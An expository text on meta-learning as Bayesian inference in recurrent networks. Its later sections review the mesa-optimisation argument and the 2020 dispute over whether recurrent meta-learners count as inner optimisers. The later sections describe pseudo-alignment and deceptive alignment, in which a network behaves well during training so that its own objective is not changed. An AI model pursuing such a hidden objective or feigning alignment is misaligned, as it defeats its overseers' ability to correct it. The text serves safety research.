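The argument concerns a network that assigns a probability to each possible next item in a sequence. Its log loss at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the item that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The losses over a sequence add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the whole sequence.

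Let $\tau$ stand for a task, $x$ for a whole sequence and $q$ for the network's probabilities. The average loss over all tasks and sequences is

$$
-\sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\sum_{x} P(x \mid \tau)\log q(x) = -\sum_{x} P(x)\log q(x), \qquad P(x) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)P(x \mid \tau)
$$

The task drops out on the right because the network never receives it, so $q$ cannot depend on it. Only the overall frequency of each sequence matters. The loss then splits into two parts:

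$$
-\sum_{x} P(x)\log q(x) = -\sum_{x} P(x)\log P(x) + \sum_{x} P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}
$$

The first part does not depend on the network. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $P$. The loss is therefore lowest when the network's probabilities match $P$.

$P$ looks like a fixed average over tasks, but its predictions adapt as data arrive. With $x_{<t}$ for the items before step $t$, the rules of conditional probability give

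$$
P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid \tau, x_{<t})
$$

The Bayesian posterior prediction is an average of the predictions for each task, weighted by how probable that task is given the data so far. The training program draws a task and then draws data from it, without computing these weights. Among training sequences that begin the same way, the tasks that generated them occur in the proportions given by Bayes' rule.

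Binz and colleagues trace the result to a theorem that Aitchison proved in 1975. A similar result holds for squared error, the measure used in the sine-wave experiments. The best prediction is then the average of the function's value over the posterior. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) defines a "Bayes Gap" that measures how far a trained network falls short of this ideal.

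The argument describes the best possible network, which training may not find. To find it, the network must be able to represent the Bayesian predictions, and gradient descent must reach them. Binz and colleagues see no problem with the first condition, because a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function, but they know of no theorem that guarantees the second. The GRU that played bandit games with 50 levers met only the first condition, because it could imitate the Gittins index but did not learn an equally good procedure from reward.

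### Two coins and a uniform prior

Suppose that each task is a coin with an unknown bias, meaning its probability of heads. If the biases in training are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the posterior prediction after $n_H$ heads and $n_T$ tails is

$$
P(\text{heads}) = \frac{n_H + 1}{n_H + n_T + 2}
$$

After three heads and one tail, this gives 4/6, or 0.67.

Suppose a second network trains only on coins that land heads with probability 0.1 or 0.9, in equal numbers. A particular sequence of three heads and one tail has probability 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 with the 0.9 coin and 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009 with the 0.1 coin. The probability that the coin is the 0.9 coin is therefore 0.0729/0.0738, or 0.988, and the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1 = 0.89. The two networks receive the same four tosses and may have the same architecture, but their predictions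 differ because meta-training has given each network a prior that matches its own task distribution.

Neither network predicts 0.75, the observed frequency of heads. In the uniform case, two thirds of the training sequences that begin with these four tosses continue with heads. Predicting 0.75 would give an average next-step loss of 0.654, whereas predicting 0.67 gives 0.637, so gradient descent pushes the prediction down.

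The table compares the two ideal predictors on other data.

| Tosses so far | Uniform biases | Bias 0.1 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 heads, 1 tail | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 30 heads, 70 tails | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 50 heads, 48 tails | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 48 heads, 50 tails | 0.49 | 0.11 |

A narrow prior makes learning fast if it includes the true task. Over a sequence of any length, the two-coin predictor's total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew the coin by at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. In general, the excess is at most $-\log P(\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the true task, so the average excess per step after $t$ steps is at most $-\log P(\tau)/t$.

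### What the state has to store

There are 1,048,576 possible histories of twenty tosses, but only 21 possible numbers of heads. The uniform predictor makes the same prediction whatever order the tosses came in, so its state only has to store the numbers of heads and tails. The two-coin predictor only has to store the difference between them, because each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 coin by nine and each tail divides them by nine. What the state has to store therefore depends on the task distribution.

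Ortega and colleagues treat the trained network as a state machine, a device that changes state with each input and gives an output at every step. In the ideal machine for the uniform coins, a head followed by a tail leads to the same state as a tail followed by a head, and the states form a grid. The team trained an LSTM with 20 cells on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses and plotted its states along the two directions in which they varied most. The plot closely resembled the grid.

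Training does not force a network to find this minimal machine, though. A network that also remembers the order of the tosses incurs no extra loss as long as its predictions are right, and separate training runs can produce different machines. The argument also does not cover sequences longer than those in training.

When a network chooses actions, the algorithm it learns depends on the training signal. If it learns to imitate experts who know which lever is best, its outputs approach the posterior probability that each lever is the best. Drawing actions from these probabilities is Thompson sampling. Training on total reward instead leads towards Bayes-optimal choices, which also take account of what the agent might learn from an action. This is harder because the agent's choices determine its training data while it is still learning to improve them.

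Ortega and colleagues also argued that meta-learning can arise when nobody has set up a task distribution. If a network with limited memory trains on one long stream of data from a single source, some state of the network must eventually recur, and these recurrences can divide the stream into episodes. Each episode starts with the network in the same state but the source in a different condition, which plays the role of the task. Designers cannot easily control what such a network learns to learn, and the paper describes the possible side effects as an open problem in AI safety.

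### Comparing LSTMs with Bayes-optimal agents

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on fourteen tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, in which an LSTM observed coin tosses, draws with three possible outcomes, or numbers from an exponential or normal distribution. The other four were bandit games with two levers. Every episode had 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten networks on each task.

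The study first compared behaviour. In the prediction tasks, it measured the divergence between the probabilities that the LSTM and an exact Bayesian predictor produced from the same data. In the bandit games, it compared rewards rather than choices, because several choices can be equally good. By both measures, the trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the Bayes-optimal agents. Networks from separate training runs behaved differently at first and then converged on the same solution, as the theory predicts. Feed-forward networks that saw only the last few steps did much worse.

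Two systems can produce the same outputs but be organised differently inside, so the researchers borrowed a test from computer science. One state machine simulates another if the second machine's states can be translated into the first's in a way that preserves both the outputs and the transitions between states. If each machine can simulate the other, they are computationally equivalent.

The LSTM's state had 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandit games, while the Bayes-optimal agents needed only two to four. The researchers reduced each LSTM's state to the same number of dimensions as the matching Bayesian state. The reduced states captured 88% to 97% of the variance in trained networks' states, but also 93% to 98% in untrained networks, so a compact state is not by itself a sign of successful learning.

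They then trained small networks on 500 episodes to translate states between the LSTM and the Bayes-optimal agent in both directions, and tested the translations on 500 other episodes. The LSTM's states, once translated, were close to the Bayes-optimal agent's actual states and gave almost the same outputs, so the Bayes-optimal agent simulated the LSTM well. When the Bayes-optimal agent's states were translated into LSTM states, the outputs did not always match.

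Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the LSTMs stored more than they needed. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same Bayesian state but may lead to different LSTM states. If so, the Bayesian state is not enough to determine which state the LSTM was in. The method may also have contributed to the mismatch, because to place a Bayesian state inside an LSTM, the researchers set only the main dimensions and filled the rest with average values, which could disturb the output.

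In the bandit games, even the states of untrained networks translated well into Bayesian ones. A large random recurrent network probably gives almost every history its own state, from which a flexible translator can recover the counts. Finding Bayesian statistics in a network's state is therefore weak evidence that the network uses them. Comparing outputs provides stronger evidence, because it also tests whether the network responds to its state as a Bayesian agent would.

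### Tracking a hidden task

Bayesian agents keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each condition the world might be in. In *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) proposed that a recurrent agent's state serves as a belief state about which task it is currently facing.

They tested this with a control agent. The ordinary agent kept its LSTM state from one attempt to the next, while the control agent lost its state after every attempt but received the task's identity from the second attempt onwards. If the task's identity is the only useful information the ordinary agent carries over, the two should perform equally well.

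In a bandit game of ten pulls, one lever always gave a reward and the other never did. Both agents averaged 9.5 rewards, because they guessed on the first pull and then always chose correctly. In a corridor with a goal at one end, both searched on the first attempt and went straight to the goal on the second, taking an average of 15.5 steps. The matching results support the proposal for these tasks, but each experiment had only two possible tasks and the agents had trained on both, so one bit of memory was enough to record which one they faced. The researchers also compared only performance and did not examine the activations.

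The proposal would also explain why Wang and colleagues' agents looked model-based on the two-step task. An agent must know how the environment responds to an action to update a belief from what happens next, but it does not need to look ahead.

### A different order of learning

A recurrent network that imitated ordinary neural-network training in its state should learn the parts of a task in the same order as ordinary training does. Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, compared networks that learned a single task by gradient descent on their weights with meta-trained LSTMs that learned while their weights stayed fixed.

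In the first experiment, each task was a linear rule that turned a list of numbers into another list. Any such rule combines independent components, each of which multiplies its input by some factor. If one component multiplies by 2 and another by 0.04, a network with several layers learns the larger factor first under gradient descent, because the update to each layer is proportional to the weights in the others. These weights start small and grow fastest for the strongest component.

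To follow the LSTM's learning, Rabinowitz paused it after each example, tried 100 different inputs from the same state and calculated the linear rule that best fit its answers. Like exact Bayesian regression, the LSTM learned all the components at almost the same rate. It needed roughly a thousandth as much data as gradient descent.

The second experiment used sums of five sine waves of different frequencies. In the third, an agent saw one of five signals at each step and had to find the best of five actions for each signal. The table shows how many times longer each kind of learner took on the slower part of a task than on the faster part.

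| Task | Slower part, compared with faster | Gradient descent | Meta-trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | Component 50 times weaker | 9 | 1.05 |
| Sum of sine waves | Highest frequency, compared with lowest | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Five signals | Last signal learned, compared with first | about 400 | 4.3 |

The large delay in the last row comes from interference. Under gradient descent, improving the response to one signal changed the responses to the others, so the agent stopped trying the actions it still needed to learn about. With a separate network for each signal, the ratio fell from about 400 to about 2. Using a separate LSTM for each signal only lowered the LSTM's ratio from 4.3 to 3.9. During its training, the right action for each signal was drawn independently, so changing its response to one signal after succeeding with another would not have helped.

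The architecture did not cause the differences in the first two experiments. When Rabinowitz trained the same kind of LSTM on a single linear rule or a single sum of waves, it learned in stages, like other networks trained by gradient descent. Meta-training went through similar stages in two of the experiments. For example, the LSTM became able to learn low frequencies before high ones. On linear rules the order was reversed, and it became able to learn the weak components first.

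These results are evidence against an inner procedure that resembles gradient descent in a deep network, but they do not rule out gradient descent on a single layer, such as the correction rule that Younger and colleagues built into fixed weights. When inputs vary equally in every direction, that rule corrects the same fraction of the error in strong and weak components on average, so it would also learn them together.

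### The same predictions from different procedures

As with the insect lengths, different procedures can give the same predictions for coins. Instead of counting heads and tails, a network can store the current prediction $p$ and the number of tosses so far, $n$, and correct the prediction after each toss:

$$
p_{\text{new}} = p + \frac{x - p}{n + 3}
$$

where $x$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. This is a gradient step on half the squared error, with a step size that shrinks as tosses accumulate, and it gives exactly the same predictions as the counts.

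A network can therefore predict like a Bayesian without running gradient descent or search. Two counts and a division are enough to predict coin flips. In the bandit games, Mikulik and colleagues' Bayes-optimal agents used indices calculated beforehand, so they did not look ahead during play either. The dispute over mesa-optimisers came to include the separate question of whether Bayesian updating is itself a kind of optimisation.

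### Tasks outside the prior

A Bayesian learner's prior limits what it can learn. Like the learner with two stored slopes, the two-coin predictor would never learn the bias of a coin outside its list, however many tosses it saw. If the coin is fair, the prediction can swing from 0.89 to 0.11 when the lead of heads over tails changes by a few tosses.

Rabinowitz's LSTMs failed in similar ways. On linear rules with components stronger than about 95% of those in training, they underestimated the strength, and more so as it increased. When Rabinowitz trained LSTMs on stronger components, this limit moved up, so the architecture did not set it. The failure was more complete with sine waves. An LSTM trained on functions containing only the three highest frequencies did not fit the two lowest at all, regardless of the data it was given.

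Alver and Precup interpret several published failures in this way. One recurrent agent learned to move a simulated ant-like robot forwards but then could not learn to move it backwards, a task which was not in its training. Other agents did badly when rewards were rare. The belief account also predicts this, because an agent that receives no evidence cannot work out which task it faces.

More data cannot turn one prior into another either. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and transformers on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then tried to adapt them by adding a short prefix before each sequence. A prefix of real tosses acts as extra evidence, so one head and five tails lower the ideal predicted probability of heads to 0.25. A longer prefix can bring the prediction close to any single coin's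 bias. But no such prefix can make the network predict optimally for an equal mixture of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, because a uniform prior updated on any series of tosses gives a posterior with at most one peak, and the mixture has two.

The experiments confirmed this limit. They also tested artificial prefixes, made of lists of numbers that gradient descent had tuned and that no real toss could produce. For a single coin with a bias of 0.2, six of these lists worked better than the best six real tosses. Tuned prefixes still could not adapt the networks fully to the mixture, whereas changing the weights could. They also made some untrained networks predict well. The Bayesian account does not explain this, because those networks had no learned prior to update.

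### Newer tests of the Bayesian account

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) found that recurrent agents can behave well without internal states that closely match Bayesian belief states. It repeated the two-way simulation test on six kinds of task, including bandits whose payouts changed over time and a cart that had to find a hidden goal. It compared standard recurrent agents with agents that had a separate recurrent part, trained only to predict observations and rewards. The agents with the separate part had internal states closer to the Bayesian ones on many of the tasks, even where both kinds of agent acted optimally.

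The extra training also affected behaviour in a harder version of the eleven-lever game, where one lever gives little reward but reveals which lever is best. Only the agents with the predictive part learned the optimal strategy. Reward alone may therefore be enough for good behaviour on easy tasks but too weak a signal when an agent has to seek information first.

How well a network performs also depends on the kind of inference the task requires. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compared small networks with exact posteriors on problems with too many hypotheses to memorise. Transformers came within a fraction of a bit of the exact answer, even on sequences much longer than those they were trained on. Mamba, a recent recurrent architecture, was good at accumulating evidence and at tracking a hidden condition that changed over time. When the hidden condition had five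 possible values, Mamba's internal states formed five clusters. It had difficulty retrieving a particular earlier item by its content.

The effective prior can also differ from the training distribution, as it did for the transformers of Raventós and colleagues that approached ridge regression after training on a finite list of tasks. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) presents a way to recover the prior a network has learned. Different priors can give the same prediction. Before the first toss, for example, the uniform and two-coin predictors both assign heads a probability of 0.5. The method therefore has the network generate a long sequence by repeatedly sampling from its own predictions, and records the final proportion of heads. Over many runs, the uniform predictor would produce proportions spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the two-coin predictor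 would produce proportions near 0.1 or 0.9. Starting the runs from real tosses recovers the posterior.

When a transformer was trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases, the sequences it generated closely matched the uniform prior, and after 5 heads and 27 tails they closely matched the exact posterior. The method also reproduced the known effects of task diversity. With more training tasks, the recovered posteriors moved away from the finite list of training tasks and towards the general family the tasks came from. With 32 tasks in linear regression, the network moved towards the list only later in training.

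A transformer trained on only eight tasks matched neither posterior on unfamiliar linear-regression tasks. Either the network departs from both kinds of Bayesian inference on those tasks, or the recovery method fails. The method assumes that the network's generated sequences settle into a pattern in which order no longer matters, and Aswadi and colleagues could not verify this for a trained transformer.

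## 2019 to 2020: the mesa-optimisation argument and the dispute over recurrent learners

Many different computations could produce the predictions of a Bayes-optimal learner. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues raised the safety concern that the computation a network learns might itself be an optimisation, and that its objective might differ from the training objective. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser and named the recurrent agents of 2016 as the closest existing work. A year later, a forum post about the same line of research started a dispute over whether these agents were evidence for mesa-optimisation.

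### Two optimisers and two objectives

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches for options that score well on an explicit objective. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights for ones that lower the loss. A program that plans moves in a game also qualifies. An image classifier generally does not, even though gradient descent has optimised it to make few errors.

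When gradient descent produces a network that also fits the definition, there are two optimisers. Gradient descent is the base optimiser, and its base objective is the loss or reward that the programmers chose. The trained network is the mesa-optimiser, and the objective it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. *Mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*. The term *mesa-optimiser* refers to the whole network and does not imply a separate agent inside it.

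Programmers can write down the base objective but not the mesa-objective. With $\theta$ for the weights and $\pi$ for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, Hubinger and colleagues summarise the relationship as

$$
\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]
$$

The left part of the formula describes training, which picks the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective. The right part describes the network, which picks the policy that scores best on the mesa-objective encoded in its weights. Training therefore affects the mesa-objective only through the network's behaviour, so it cannot distinguish two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour. The formula assumes the network finds the best policy for its mesa-objective, which a real network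 might not.

The paper's example is an agent trained to navigate mazes in which every door is red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In these mazes, an agent that seeks doors earns the same reward as one that seeks red things. In new mazes with blue doors and other red objects, the door-seeker still goes to the door, while the red-seeker goes to a red object. The door-seeker is robustly aligned because its objective still agrees with the base objective in the new mazes, while the red-seeker is pseudo-aligned because its objective agrees only on the training data.

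A pseudo-aligned agent could be dangerous because it might remain capable while pursuing the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment problem" for the task of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. The outer alignment problem is to choose a base objective that matches what the programmers want.

Pseudo-alignment can arise in several ways. A cleaning robot might optimise the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner, which works well until it finds that it can also vacuum up the soil in a potted plant. Another robot's objective might be to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and it would clean only as long as it wrongly predicted that cleaning destroys dirt. The most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a network models the base objective and behaves well during training to prevent training from changing its own objective. This requires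 the network to reason about its own training, which is far more than the small recurrent agents of 2016 needed to do.

The red-door test can reveal a wrong goal, but it cannot establish that the agent searches, because a simple network that turns towards the largest red patch in view would fail in the same way. Hubinger and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, the one a system appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour. Even a system that does no search, such as a bottle cap, has a behavioural objective, though a trivial one.

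Hubinger and colleagues' main illustration is human evolution, which they present as an evocative analogy that would not survive close scrutiny. Evolution selects organisms for passing on their genes, and it produced human brains, which plan and pursue goals of their own, such as food and company. People who choose not to have children do badly by evolution's standard. Critics of the paper's definition noted that humans might not qualify as mesa-optimisers, since the brain presumably has no part that explicitly encodes an objective for the rest to maximise.

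### Why training might favour an inner optimiser

The argument for expecting mesa-optimisers starts with a measure of optimisation power in which an optimiser supplies one bit each time it halves the set of remaining options. Finding one good policy among 1,024 takes ten halvings, or 10 bits. The base optimiser can supply these bits during training by tuning the network's learned responses, or the network can supply them while it runs by computing what to do in each case.

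A network can play noughts and crosses perfectly by following simple rules learned in training, without searching during play. Chess and Go have far too many positions for this to be easy, and the best programs of the time combined learned judgements with a hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network trained to play chess well, with reasonable limits on computation, would plausibly have to learn to do something like tree search itself.

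They turn this idea into a toy model. An environment has $N$ instances, such as mazes, and each requires a completely different policy. The base optimiser has $P$ bits to spend. Producing a network that can supply $x$ bits of its own on any instance costs $f(x)$, and the remaining bits go into direct tuning, divided among the $N$ instances. The total optimisation applied to each instance is

$$
\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad \text{subject to } f(x) \le P
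$$

and the model assumes that training selects the $x$ that makes this total largest. The division by $N$ drives the result. Direct tuning has to cover every instance, while the network can spend all its own $x$ bits on whichever instance it faces.

The paper leaves $f$ unspecified. For illustration, let $P = 100$ and $f(x) = x^2$, so that each extra bit of inner optimisation uses more of the budget than the last. Setting the derivative $1 - 2x/N$ to zero gives $x = N/2$, up to a limit of 10, where the whole budget is used up.

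| Instances, $N$ | Best $x$ | Cost, $x^2$ | Direct tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total with $x = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Inner optimisation adds 1% to the total with two instances, doubles it with 20 and multiplies it by ten with 100.

Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions. It assumes that the optimisation needed to build an inner optimiser doesn't depend on the number of instances, on the grounds that a general search procedure looks much the same everywhere. It also treats bits supplied in training and at run time as interchangeable, and it leaves out the limit that available computation sets on $x$.

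The result also depends on the shape of $f$. Suppose any inner optimisation requires 80 bits of basic machinery, so that $f(x) = 80 + x^2$ for every $x$ above zero. With 20 instances, the best network with an inner optimiser now reaches a total of about 4.5, while direct tuning alone reaches 5. Inner optimisation does better only with 23 or more instances. Even then, gradient descent might miss it, because half of the machinery brings no benefit. The paper calls this problem reachability. A training method that improves a network by small steps needs a path of gradually better networks leading to the optimiser.

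A more basic difficulty in applying the model to recurrent learners is that it assumes every instance needs a completely different policy. Bandit games differ in which lever pays best, but one short procedure can handle them all by recording each lever's payouts and using that record to choose. This procedure adapts to each game while the network runs, so it provides optimisation in the model's sense, but it need not search. The model therefore supports the case for inner learning more strongly than the case for inner search.

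### Compression, memory and time

Another argument concerns compression. A route through a maze with 1,000 left-or-right turns takes 1,000 bits to write out, whereas a general path-finding procedure has a short description however long the maze is. If training favours networks with short descriptions, it might produce a general maze-solver even from a single training maze. Real training does have some preference for simple functions, but Hubinger and colleagues consider it unclear how far that preference extends to optimisers, since gradient descent adjusts weights rather than selecting the shortest program.

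The network's properties also matter. An expressive architecture can represent more procedures, possibly including optimisers. Memory lets a network save intermediate results and finish a long computation over several steps. The paper gives recurrent networks as an example of both properties. It also suggests that predicting human behaviour could favour mesa-optimisers, because a network that can model human reasoning about goals might reuse the same mechanism to make its own choices.

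Other pressures make a network less likely to learn to search. A penalty on running time favours heuristics worked out in advance over search. Training on a narrow range of tasks reduces the benefit of search, and providing a hand-written search procedure might reduce the benefit of learning one.

An LSTM trained across many tasks has varied tasks and a memory, so it meets several of the conditions that might favour mesa-optimisation and is a sensible place to look for it. But the paper's claims about what training might favour are hypotheses, and meeting the conditions does not show that a particular network searches.

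### The nearest existing examples

Hubinger and colleagues ran no experiments. They expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimiser, because researchers could see little of what happens inside networks and had no precise general definition of an optimiser.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" compared its idea with existing work, singling out the agents of Wang and colleagues and of Duan and colleagues. It summarised Wang and colleagues as arguing that a network that solves extremely varied tasks without retraining must be running its own learning procedure. The paper said this kind of research "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research". It also cited Duan and colleagues as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimisation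 algorithms. On this basis, it suggested that a network might learn the whole of a planning agent, including the internal steps that programmers had so far built in by hand.

A learning procedure is not necessarily an optimiser. The paper counts the usual machine learning algorithms as optimisers because they search through possible parameters. But a network can also learn by applying a fixed formula, as in the insect problem, and the 2016 experiments did not establish which kind of procedure the agents used.

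### The 2020 exchange

In 2020, Adam Scholl published a summary of an interview with Matt Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research and a co-author of the 2018 dopamine proposal. Scholl reported that Botvinick's group had trained a recurrent network on related tasks and a second learning algorithm had appeared inside it, although the group had not set out to design a meta-learning algorithm. According to the summary, the effect requires only a system with memory, weights trained by reinforcement learning, and a series of similar tasks. One reader responded that learning after the weights are frozen was evidence that mesa-optimisation is likely and hard to avoid, but later became less sure.

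Rohin Shah made the objection that changed this reader's mind. He argued that the best policy in a bandit game depends on past rewards, and that reinforcement learning, when it works, finds policies close to the best one. A well-trained agent will therefore explore at first and then settle on the better lever, so seeing this happen shouldn't change anyone's beliefs much. Shah compared the agent with a network that plays the video game Pong and looks at the ball before moving its paddle. Both respond to what they observe, but people call only the bandit player's response "learning", because researchers had already designed algorithms for bandits and called them learning algorithms.

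Bayes' rule makes the objection precise. Let $S$ mean that a network searches internally and $I$ that it improves with frozen weights. Then

$$
\frac{P(S \mid I)}{P(\text{not } S \mid I)} = \frac{P(I \mid S)}{P(I \mid \text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)}
$$

If training has succeeded, improvement is almost certain whether or not the network searches, so the first fraction on the right is close to 1. Someone who gave search a 10% chance before the experiment should still give it about 10% afterwards.

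Shah's premise about training has exceptions, as Shah acknowledged. Duan and colleagues' GRU, for example, fell well short of the Gittins index on the long game with 50 levers. Training was therefore not certain to find a good inner procedure. The experiments provided evidence about how well training works, but not about the mechanism it produces. Learning with fixed weights was also not new, since LSTMs had already done it in 2001.

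Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper, agreed with Shah that the result was not new evidence for mesa-optimisation because it gave no information about internal structure. Scholl found this hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the same research as the closest to producing mesa-optimisers. The two positions are compatible, because a system can be the closest known candidate by having memory and being trained on varied tasks, even though the published tests don't show whether it meets the definition.

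Nevan Wichers had made a similar objection before Shah, using Harlow's task with two pictures. An agent could usually pick whichever picture had recently brought the most reward and occasionally pick at random. Such an agent would improve within each episode without considering possible actions or evaluating them against an objective.

### Bayesian inference and maze agents

The writer Gwern Branwen replied that researchers in the field usually claim more than this for their networks. They say the networks learn to do Bayesian inference, and that the state holds the sufficient statistics of the best possible learner. Later evidence supports much of this on simple tasks. Binz and colleagues, including Botvinick and Wang, built a research programme on the finding that meta-learning can construct Bayes-optimal learning algorithms.

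This reply is a good answer to the suggestion that the agents merely repeat whatever won recently, but it is much weaker as evidence of search. To explain the idea, Branwen quoted a 2002 description in which training compiles an optimal learning strategy that the agent then loads. If so, the base optimiser, in the toy model's terms, did the computationally intensive optimisation during training, and the agent only carries out the resulting procedure.

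Whether Bayesian updating counts as optimisation depends on how broadly one uses the word. Under the 2019 definition, a network that computes its prediction from two counts is not an optimiser. A network that kept a list of candidate biases and scored each against the tosses would come closer, but it would still be forming a belief and would not need to rank actions by a goal.

Scholl's own defence relied partly on Duan and colleagues' maze agents. Scholl wrote that it was hard to imagine how an agent could reliably find the target in an unfamiliar maze without something that deserves to be called searching. But the definition concerns search inside the network, and an agent can search a maze without searching internally. For example, a person who keeps one hand on the wall will find the exit of many mazes without comparing routes. The agents' shorter second attempts show that they remembered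 something from the first, which could be the target's location or a habit of turning a certain way at a familiar corner.

Scholl also pointed to the two-step task, which Wang and colleagues had adapted from psychology to test for planning. This was the most relevant evidence available, because planning by looking ahead is a form of search. But Wang and colleagues suspected that their network followed a fixed rule that would produce the same choices as planning.

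Another argument was based on the brain. If dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex in the way Botvinick's group proposed, and if the prefrontal cortex searches when people plan, then at least one learning system has produced another that searches. Larger artificial systems might do the same. This argument does not require the small LSTMs to search, so Shah's objection does not refute it. But it does depend on the dopamine proposal, and later experiments on mice have cast doubt on dopamine's role. Steven Byrnes, another participant, doubted that "mesa-optimiser" was a good term for this relationship within the brain. In *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, Byrnes (2020) had distinguished mesa-optimisers from learning systems that another system guides with rewards while they run, as deeper parts of the brain may guide the cortex.

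The disagreement was partly about what "search" means. Scholl joked about being a "search panpsychist", someone who sees search everywhere. Shah replied that on such a broad reading, any generally intelligent agent trained by reinforcement learning is a mesa-optimiser by definition, because general intelligence includes learning quickly. No experiment could then make mesa-optimisation more or less likely in such agents. On a narrow reading, experiments could provide evidence, but these had measured only behaviour. Shah's objection therefore succeeds on either reading, and the defenders would have needed evidence from inside the networks to answer it.

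### Search-type and control-type mesa-optimisers

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski thought the focus on search left out an important class of systems. In an earlier post, *Selection vs Control*, Demski had distinguished two kinds of optimisation and criticised the 2019 paper for covering only one. A selection process can examine many options and keep the best, while a control process acts on the world as it goes and never gets to try the alternatives. A guided rocket, for example, can correct its course repeatedly but can't repeat the flight and choose the best attempt. A controller also doesn't need to represent its goal explicitly. A thermostat's target temperature might be just the position of a dial.

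In response to Scholl's post, Demski applied this distinction to trained networks. A search-type mesa-optimiser looks through options inside the network, while a control-type one uses learned responses to steer towards an outcome without internal search. The recurrent agents might be control-type mesa-optimisers even if they do not search.

Demski at first thought control-type mesa-optimisers were less worrying, because a controller such as a thermostat does not plan against people. Inner learning algorithms made this less reassuring, because an agent that can learn within an episode could adapt to new situations and behave in ways nobody anticipated, even if each step is a simple correction. A safety method that discourages search by penalising long computations might also miss controllers, which compute very little.

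The drawback of this broader category is that it includes so many systems. The scalar learner that corrects its estimate after each example is a controller in this sense, and so is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, but neither seems dangerous. Whether a control-type system is a safety concern must depend on other properties, such as the range of situations it can handle and how much it can affect.

Demski also asked when adaptation amounts to learning a new procedure. If rainy days always come in pairs, a model that predicts a second rainy day after the first has improved after a single example, but it has only applied a stored regularity. If the weather patterns keep changing, so that rain sometimes comes in longer streaks and sometimes alternates with sunshine, the model has to infer the current pattern. With enough variety, a general method of adapting might be easier to learn than every pattern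 separately. Demski thought only the general method should count as an inner learner, and did not know whether the recurrent agents had one.

Another commenter, Vaniver, drew a similar line between locating a task among those already learned and learning a new one. The distinction matters because a safety argument may rely on what a system cannot do. A system that only recognises familiar tasks should stay within its known abilities, while one that learns new tasks might gain abilities after testing. Vaniver placed the bandit agents firmly among the systems that only recognise tasks. Linear-regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues later made a comparable distinction measurable, on a scale from using a stored list of tasks to performing ridge regression.

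Demski first called the reported results significant evidence that mesa-optimisation was common in existing systems, but later described them as only a small amount of evidence. Demski still came to expect inner alignment problems to be more common than previously thought, because the gradual scale from simple responses to general learning made them seem less exotic. This change came from thinking about the concepts and had little to do with the experiments.

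### What a plain LSTM can compute

An architecture may be badly suited to search even if search would be useful. In a later discussion, Byrnes doubted that a plain LSTM could learn anything like an efficient tree search. To search a game tree, a program has to query a model of the game, keep track of its position, play out an imaginary line of moves, return to an earlier point and update its evaluation. An LSTM's basic operations do not match these steps. It could perhaps emulate them, as it could emulate a general-purpose computer, but Byrnes expected this to be orders of magnitude less efficient.

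Byrnes had similar doubts about methods that store many past episodes and replay them, because an LSTM's state is a poor place for a large, unstructured database. More broadly, Byrnes thought that people would design the learning algorithms of advanced AI directly, as they had designed earlier ones, and that training would not have to discover them inside an unsuitable network.

For tree search, time may be a tighter limit than memory. Two choices at each of ten moves give 1,024 possible sequences. A network that tried them one at a time would need to store only the current sequence and the best one so far. But a standard LSTM updates its state once per input and then has to act, so it can't try 1,024 sequences one at a time between moves. It would have to evaluate many sequences in parallel, spread the work over several moves, or search only a few moves ahead.

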